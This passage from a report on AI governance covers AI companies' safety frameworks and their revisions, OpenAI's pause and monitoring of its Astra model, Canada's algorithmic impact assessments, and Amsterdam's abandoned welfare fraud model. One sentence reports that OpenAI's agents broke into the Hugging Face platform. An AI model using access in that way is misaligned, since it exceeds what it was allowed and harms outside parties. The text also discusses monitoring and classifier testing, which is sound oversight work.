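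The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and asked how far this broke its promises. The timing supports the criticism. By Anthropic's own account, the situation it feared, in which pausing would hand the lead to careless rivals, had not yet arisen, and it already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023.

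The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, took a middle position in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. GovAI welcomed the Risk Reports, though they still relied largely on Anthropic's own account. It also worried that other companies would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their promises.

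OpenAI had already adopted an exception of this kind in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also criticised the framework for not specifying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

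Anthropic was more open about its revision than Google had been about dropping its weapons exclusion, since it published the old versions, a list of changes and its reasons. But neither company needed the consent of anyone outside it to make these changes.

### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed

The threshold for automated AI research shows how much depends on the company's judgement. Anthropic meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, two years' progress in one is equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and concedes that the threshold "has proven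 difficult to operationalize".

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was low. For the August report, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

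The disagreement was narrow. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private report implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just short of double. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, but readers could not check this because Anthropic had redacted some of the evidence.

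On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The declaration appeared in a filing with the American securities regulator shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be held liable for misleading investors in such filings, which may have encouraged the disclosure. METR's review, published five days earlier, may also have influenced it, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

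Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop. Its plan for this stage includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, tests of whether its models behave as intended, and internal testing that finds more ways round its classifiers than outside participants in its reward scheme do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company reached a version of this last goal, for its biological weapons classifiers, on 6 October, almost three months early. This suggests that a public deadline can help a company get safety work done, although Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself.

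### When a framework changed what a company did

The clearest case of a framework adding a safeguard is the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model crossed the weapons threshold, so it applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Anthropic's framework had already specified these protections, and the company cited it as the reason for using them.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report. Anthropic then revised its assessment of the weapons risk. The duty to write a public report may have helped reveal the gap, but the framework had not ensured that the classifiers worked continuously.

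OpenAI's framework was tested in August 2026, when the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities (Constantin, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, 2026). OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

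The finding about Astra also led directly to a new safeguard. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used software tools, including outside training and tests. This took substantial resources, as OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

But OpenAI did not fully halt Astra's development, which the 2025 framework appears to require for a Critical model until the company has specified suitable safeguards. Some training continued under stricter security. It is debatable whether OpenAI broke its own rule, because the evidence was preliminary and the company was still writing new security requirements. The framework was only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI also cited an incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 1 September OpenAI was preparing a broad release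 in which only selected testers could use the strongest cyber tools (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*).

Anthropic's latest delay is weaker evidence that frameworks work. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as aiming to hold the company "to a higher standard of safety". Neither article reports that the Responsible Scaling Policy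 required the delay. Anthropic had declared its research threshold met three weeks earlier, but it was also facing protests and public criticism from safety researchers.

### Promises to governments

Companies have also made safety promises to governments. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House, and nine more joined later. The commitments included having outsiders test models before release, protecting unreleased model weights, and reporting publicly on models' capabilities and limits.

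Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. Protection of model weights was the weakest area, with an average of 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security would still score zero if it disclosed nothing, so the scores don't show how safe the weights were. They also don't show how much companies would have done without the commitments.

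Voluntary outside testing also depends on the company's continued cooperation. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. Each promised to define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The commitment spread the practice, and 12 companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is hard to reconcile with the commitment, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for careless competitors.

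SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored those 12 frameworks in late 2025 against 65 criteria based on practice in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 would have scored only 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development. These scores are lower than those for the White House commitments partly because SaferAI judged the frameworks against an outside standard, whereas Wang and colleagues measured companies against their own promises. The scores also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

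### What the law now enforces

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act turn parts of these voluntary documents into legal duties. The state laws place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act. Companies that do not sign the code, such as Meta, must show that they comply by other means.

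| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Publishing | Framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Similar to California | Framework and model reports go to the EU's AI Office; public summaries where necessary |
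| Following its own text | Required | Required | Required of companies that sign the code's safety chapter |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Generally within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who sets the capability threshold | The company | The company | The company, but the AI Office can challenge its assessment |
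| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but they let it change the framework. Under California's SB 53, a company that makes a material change must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did, if it explained why. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's.

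Legally requiring companies to follow their own safety frameworks may also encourage them to promise less in the documents that bind them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for the Californian and European rules, while keeping practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents where legal requirements differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company that breaches its more ambitious document may therefore not breach the legal one, although SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

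Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed only if they judge a model's risks acceptable. Each company writes the first definition of unacceptable risk, but European law gives the European Commission some authority over releases. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if it finds serious grounds for concern, require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

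*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes American legislation that would require testing and limit the pace of development. According to Ortutay, the law would block companies from training or deploying models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would restore something like the condition that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February, but apply it to competitors too.

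## Canada's mandatory algorithmic impact assessment

Canadian government departments have less freedom than AI companies, which write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them. Before a department automates a decision about someone, it must answer a standard questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the resulting score determines which safeguards it must give that person. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government administration, imposed this requirement in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. Departments had to comply from April 2020.

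### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, meaning one that affects a person's or business's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* include software that scores clients, summarises a file for the officer deciding eligibility, or filters job applicants' résumés. A system can be covered even if it does not use AI or an officer makes the final decision, and a pilot is covered if it affects real clients. A program that only checks whether an applicant is 18, where the regulations clearly set that age limit, is not covered because it replaces no judgement.

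About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes, is exempt because of the statute that created it. National security systems are also exempt, although the government advises departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can.

The requirement covers systems developed or bought before April 2020 only if a department has since modified them significantly. The cut-off matters for tools such as Chinook, which the immigration department has used since 2018 to condense visa files into short summaries. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) recounts lawyers' complaints that officers relied on the summaries and refused applicants in generic terms. The department replies that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions.

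A department completes the assessment at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. It publishes the second version on the government's open data portal and must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, a senior civil servant who also answers for its results, is responsible for completing, publishing and updating the assessment.

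### What the four levels require

The score places a system at one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The table shows the main duties in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the proposals that preceded the latest amendments in June 2025.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
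| Notice | Plain-language notice that a system makes or assists the decision | Same as Level I | Notice also directs clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General account of how the system works, on a website | Also individual reasons for any refusal or regulatory action | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
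| Human involvement | System can decide alone; staff can override it | Same as Level I | A person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Approval to operate | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* was similar, but it required no notice at Level I and no specific approval at Levels I and II. At the upper levels, the directive takes some authority away from programme managers. They need the deputy head's consent to launch a Level III system and the consent of ministers outside the department to launch a Level IV system, but the directive gives nobody outside the government a veto.

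Peer review is the main outside check on the department's answers. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers should compare the answers with the system's documentation and, if they find discrepancies, pause until the department has dealt with them. But the department chooses the reviewers and may pay them, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The department can also reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. The arrangement is closer to a second-party audit than to a third-party one. Systems at Level I, the lowest level, get no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system at that level also avoids the experts who might have noticed the error.

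### How the scoring works

The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk points come from six areas: the project (22), the system (17), the algorithm (15), the type of decision (8), its impact on people (52) and the data (55). Mitigation covers consultation (10 points) and measures to reduce risk (67), such as data quality checks, audit trails, appeal routes and privacy protections.

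If a department earns less than 80% of the mitigation points, its risk score stands. If it earns 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, gives the level:

- Level I: 0% to 25%
- Level II: 26% to 50%
- Level III: 51% to 75%
- Level IV: 76% to 100%

Suppose a department pays a winter heating benefit and wants a model to identify and refuse ineligible claims. The project team's answers give it 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 9 for the algorithm, 5 for the decision, 27 for impact and 28 for data, for a total of 90, or 53% of the maximum. The team also claims 61 mitigation points, or 79%. That is just short of the 80% needed for a deduction, so the system is at Level III. An officer must make the final decision on each claim, and the deputy head must approve the system.

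The team then revises one answer about its safeguards and gains one point, while the model, its data and the claimants stay the same. The system now has 62 of 77 mitigation points, or 80.5%, so the tool deducts 15% of the risk score of 90, or 13.5 points. The new score of 76.5 is 45% of the maximum, which puts the system at Level II. The model can now refuse claims on its own, and nobody above the assistant deputy minister has to approve it.

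The extra point might reflect a real improvement, such as a better appeal process. But it is based on the team's own answer, and at the design stage some answers can only describe plans. The second assessment and the peer review are supposed to catch plans that were never carried out.

The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and only if its risk score is not far above a boundary. A system that scores about 44 to 49 points before the deduction drops from Level II to Level I, which removes the peer review. One that scores roughly 86 to 99 points drops from Level III to Level II. One that scores about 129 to 149 points can drop from Level IV to Level III, which removes the need for Treasury Board approval.

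Another rule can make scores too low. A team that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the team gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer because the team lacks information.

### Missing and late assessments

Departments were slow to publish their assessments. By February 2021 only one had appeared, submitted by the Treasury Board, according to Borthwick's (2021) *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. That October, Reevely (2021) counted two in *Federal rules on AI too narrow and risk 'damaging public trust'*. The total reached five by the government's third review of the directive in 2022, and 18 by April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives,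 new research database shows*. By August 2024 there were 22, nearly half of them concerning the immigration department, according to Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*.

The government uses far more automated systems than that. Its first public AI register, released in November 2025, listed 409 systems at 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 39% of them, or about 160, were already in production. Many of these may not need an assessment. The study classed 86% of the registered systems as internal tools, and many of those, such as chatbots that search documents, may support no administrative decision. The register also includes systems from the tax agency, which is exempt. Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without a count of the systems that the directive covers, but gaps seem likely.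 Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, wrote in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the assessments are meant to be on the open data portal "(and some are)".

In one early dispute, the Department of National Defence had not completed an assessment for two AI-based services it used to help recruit executives. It explained that AI had not made the final hiring decisions. The department may not have broken any rule, because the directive did not yet cover hiring. The directive now covers résumé screening even if people make the final choice, so the same explanation would not be enough today.

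In *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, officials who worked on AI policy at the Treasury Board's secretariat, offered reasons for the low count: the directive applied only to new systems, the pandemic had diverted staff, and many institutions might not have known about the rules. They also found that the directive set no deadline for publication, so a department could release its assessment long after launching the system.

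Non-compliance can in theory lead to financial penalties for officials and limits on an institution's authority. At the time of the third review, the secretariat had never taken disciplinary action under the directive. The secretariat advises departments on their assessments, but they don't have to consult it.

### What the government's reviews changed

The secretariat originally had to review the directive every six months and now must do so every two years. An internal draft review from March 2021, which Reevely obtained through an access-to-information request, warned that the rules left out hiring and other internal uses of AI and did not explicitly require departments to test models for bias. Scassa told Reevely that the draft covered the directive's text but not how it had worked in practice, including whether anyone was using it.

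The third review also found that the directive did not define the "meaningful explanation" that departments owed people, and that departments could keep peer reviews secret. In April 2023 the government extended the rules to decisions about its own employees and required bias tests of models as well as data. Departments also had to publish the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launching a system.

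The fourth review, which began in 2024, dealt more directly with compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) included a goal to "increase and verify" compliance. It proposed that the assistant deputy minister approve each assessment and, before launch, send the secretariat a summary of how the system met the directive's requirements. The secretariat would publish a yearly overview. These summaries would make it easier to see who had complied, but the official in charge of the programme would still be the one vouching for the system. The review also proposed ending the duty to release the source code of government-owned systems, which would leave outsiders with less to examine.

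The June 2025 amendments strengthened senior officials' accountability and the rules on testing and monitoring, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The questionnaire has also grown to 106 questions, from 85 in an earlier version of the secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (51 on risk and 34 on mitigation).

### What the assessments have revealed and changed

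William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, uses the published assessments to find out how automated systems sort clients' applications, because they are the main public source on the immigration department's systems. Tao and other lawyers had repeatedly asked the department for its analyses of how these systems affect different groups, such as women or older people, with little success. In 2024 the department published one such analysis alongside its assessment of a tool that triages applications to an international youth work programme. The lawyers learned from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants.

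Tao has criticised the assessment process but called this disclosure "unheard of". The assessment clearly revealed something new, although the most useful details came from the accompanying analysis. Kaye does not report that Tao used the information to win a case or that the department changed the tool.

Applicants without a lawyer may get less from these documents. Das, Tamura and colleagues compared the assessment and peer review of another triage system, for visitor visas, with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and procedural safeguards, while applicants used each other's experiences to work out how officials might have decided. The assessment also did not adequately capture the harm that long waits and uncertainty did to applicants. People who post on Reddit may not be typical applicants. They were also discussing the whole visa process,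 so the study can't show how much of their confusion came from the triage system.

Neither the government's reviews nor these studies identify a system that a department stopped or redesigned because of its assessment. Amsterdam, by contrast, stopped a welfare fraud model after an assessment and a pilot. The public might never hear about a bad idea that a Canadian team dropped after its first assessment, because departments have to publish only the final assessment of a system that is about to go into use.

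### Why the institution matters

Andrew Selbst, an American legal scholar, offers an explanation for such modest results in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021). An assessment requires knowledge that only the people building the system have, so a regulator has to give them some discretion and rely on their good faith. Their organisation's pressures affect how they use that discretion. In a company, managers want to make a profit and avoid legal liability, and a frank description of a likely harm could delay a product or help someone sue. Selbst therefore expects that companies will struggle, at least at first, to reduce harm early through assessments.

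Selbst was writing mainly about companies, which have profits to protect. A Canadian department may instead have a backlog to clear and a minister who wants faster service. Its staff know that a higher score brings more duties and requires approval at a more senior level, so they have a reason to resolve doubtful answers in their own favour, even if nobody lies. The same problem can affect the fundamental rights impact assessment in the EU's AI Act, which the organisation deploying the system also completes itself.

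Courts can enforce requirements for impact assessments, as they do in American environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, federal agencies must study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Opponents can sue over an inadequate study, and a court can set aside the approval until the agency corrects the study. But in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), a dispute over a proposed ski resort in a national forest, the Supreme Court held that the act allows unwise decisions if they are informed, so courts can't use it to reject a project for being harmful. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), which concerned a railway in Utah, the Court also told judges to give agencies substantial deference on whether a study is adequate.

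Even so, an agency that could be sued has a reason to take the study seriously, because a delay can be expensive. It may also write a longer document mainly to protect itself in court. The Canadian directive has neither the comment period nor the period for legal challenge that Reisman and colleagues proposed. A person refused a benefit can challenge the refusal, but the directive gives outsiders no procedure for demanding a missing assessment or delaying a system whose assessment is poor.

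### The case for assessments

One defence of the assessment is that it makes people think about harm while the design is still easy to change. Fenwick McKelvey, a communications scholar at Concordia University who took part in consultations on the Canadian tool, told Borthwick that assessment could help change the design process so that it takes social impacts into account. This is plausible, particularly since the directive requires legal advice from the concept stage. The officials who run the process told Kaye that assessments had improved over five years, and were better when lawyers and subject specialists worked on them with technical staff. These officials have an interest in the scheme's success, and their account is evidence that the documents improved but doesn't show that the systems did.

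The other defence of assessments is that they leave a record others can use, which Selbst thinks is valuable even if compliance is incomplete. The Canadian evidence for this defence is stronger. Lawyers and researchers have used the published assessments, and the government drew on them to compile its 2025 AI register. The record is least useful where a department has ignored the directive, because outsiders may then have no document to question and may not know the system exists.

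## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, stopped after assessment and a pilot

No Canadian department is known to have stopped a system because of its impact assessment. In November 2023, Amsterdam's city government stopped Smart Check, a model that scored applications for welfare benefits. The city had completed several impact assessments, tested the model for bias, consulted welfare recipients and tried the model on real applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, examined the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center republished their main article as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

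The city gave the journalists several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. The journalists wrote tests for city staff to run, and the staff returned totals for each group. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that this required some trust and that the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results, but saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures.

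### What the model was meant to replace

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. They may request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

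The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's initial screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. One city document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up contributions from the features, so staff could see what had raised or lowered a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 was flagged for investigation. The model did not decide who received benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made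 the final decision.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had wrongly suspected one group more often than others, the model could learn to do the same. The past cases were also unrepresentative. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

### Assessments, reviews and the recipients' council

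The city excluded gender, nationality and postcodes (which can indicate ethnicity) from the model's inputs. It assessed the model's effects on data protection and human rights, and trained staff not to rely too heavily on the score. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, opposed the plan. City staff presented it to the council in autumn 2021, and the council remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam,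 the council also objected to the lack of democratic control and to using age as a risk factor.

The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but the project continued. The council could influence the model's design but had no power to stop the project.

### How the city measured and corrected bias

The city measured bias by comparing the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. Other measures can lead to a different conclusion about bias, as Lighthouse Reports' figures for the original model show.

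| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The measures conflict partly because the share of applications that merited investigation differed between the two groups. The figures imply that this share was about 60% for non-Dutch applicants and 47% for Dutch ones, at least according to the city's labels. When these rates differ, an imperfect model generally can't be equally fair by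 every measure.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city then ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

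The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others when the model learns, so that membership of a group no longer predicts the outcome in the data.

For example, suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, and investigators judged 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western applications worth investigating. If nationality made no difference, each group would have 50 such applications. A common method therefore gives each of the 40 Western applications a weight of 1.25 (50 ÷ 40) and each of the 60 non-Western applications a weight of 0.83 (50 ÷ 60). Among the remaining applications, it gives the 60 Western ones less weight and the 40 non-Western ones more. In the weighted data, half of each group is judged worth investigating, so features that indicate nationality are less useful for prediction.

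Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions, and the gap in wrong flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate.

However, the city had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked how the model treated parents. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were mistaken also widened substantially. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model could pass a test for migrants as a whole and still discriminate against migrant women.

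### The live pilot

In 2023, the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The city says the pilot ran from April to August, but Lighthouse Reports says it started in June.

The city had built the model to reduce investigations, but the journalists found that it led to more of them and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The direction of bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

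The city gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer wrong flags, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about how the pilot compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says in its methodology that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could compare the pilot only with caseworkers' earlier results, and the applicants may have differed between the two periods.

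The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. It had learned from data in which over half the cases merited investigation. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal of bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. For example, if the model wrongly flagged 80 people from equal numbers of men and women, a 22% gap would mean 44 women and 36 men, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The pilot therefore gave the city good reason to doubt that its correction had worked, but weaker evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women or Dutch nationals.

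### Who stopped it

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others on the project wanted about another year to improve it. In early November 2023, de Zwart formally recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown that its need for the model justified the risk of automating unequal treatment.

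Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs (a member of the city's executive), told the elected city council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Council members had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and nobody had asked them to vote on it. They endorsed the decision in April 2024, after receiving the final evaluation and a technical briefing.

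The Participation Council, which ceased to exist in 2024, had called for the same outcome 20 months earlier. Its letter led to changes in the model's inputs, but the alderman, Groot Wassink, ended the project because of the pilot results. He later said that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The results gave opponents in the city council evidence to use against him, whereas the recipients' objection had done him little political harm.

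The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. The first figure is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work.

### Did the safeguards work?

The assessment and pilot can be read as a success. The city looked for bias, tested its correction on real applicants and gave up the model when it could not rule out discrimination. The model never reached most of the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in the city. The city also let journalists examine the failure, and few of the organisations in the earlier cases accepted that much scrutiny.

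De Zwart sees the project as "fundamentally a bad idea" that the city pursued despite using every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend. On this reading, the assessments gave officials confidence to continue when they should have stopped. Before the pilot, the city described the model in its register as fairer than the existing process for almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at choosing cases. Those claims were still in the register in September 2025, two years after the pilot, although the model's status was "out of use".

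The record supports the first reading for the pilot but not for the impact assessments, since the project passed every formal review before the city tried the model on live applications. The assessments may have helped indirectly by making officials look for bias, but nothing suggests they led the city to consider stopping. No bias test can answer De Zwart's deeper objection, which concerns whether a government may use other people's past behaviour to decide whom to suspect. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, said such questions were political or ethical and "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

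After stopping the model, the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in welfare decisions but postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision with biased results. Applicants avoided any additional harm the model would have done, but there is no evidence that wrongful investigations fell below their previous level.

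### Two cases in which outsiders forced change

The Dutch government had already lost a court case over SyRI (System Risk Indication), which let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of personal data, such as work, taxes, benefits and housing, to identify people who might be committing fraud. Civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV brought the case, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorising SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how it worked. The judgment ended SyRI's legal basis, and the government did not appeal. But the court accepted that governments could use new technology against fraud, which left room for more transparent projects such as Smart Check.

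The childcare benefits scandal did far more damage. Over six years, the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many fell into debt because officials demanded large repayments, sometimes over small mistakes. The authority used an algorithm to select applications for checks, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. The government resigned in January 2021. The algorithm was only part of the cause, since harsh rules and the officials who enforced them put suspected parents into debt.

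In both cases, a body outside the agency running the system could compel disclosure or impose consequences, but it acted only after the government had used the system on people for years. Amsterdam stopped its model without a court order, within months of first using it on live applications. Still, the earlier cases probably influenced the decision, and without them the city might have given de Koning another year. City officials designed Smart Check knowing about the scandal, in which an algorithm had helped bring down a government, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes political pressure growing before they ended it.

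### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

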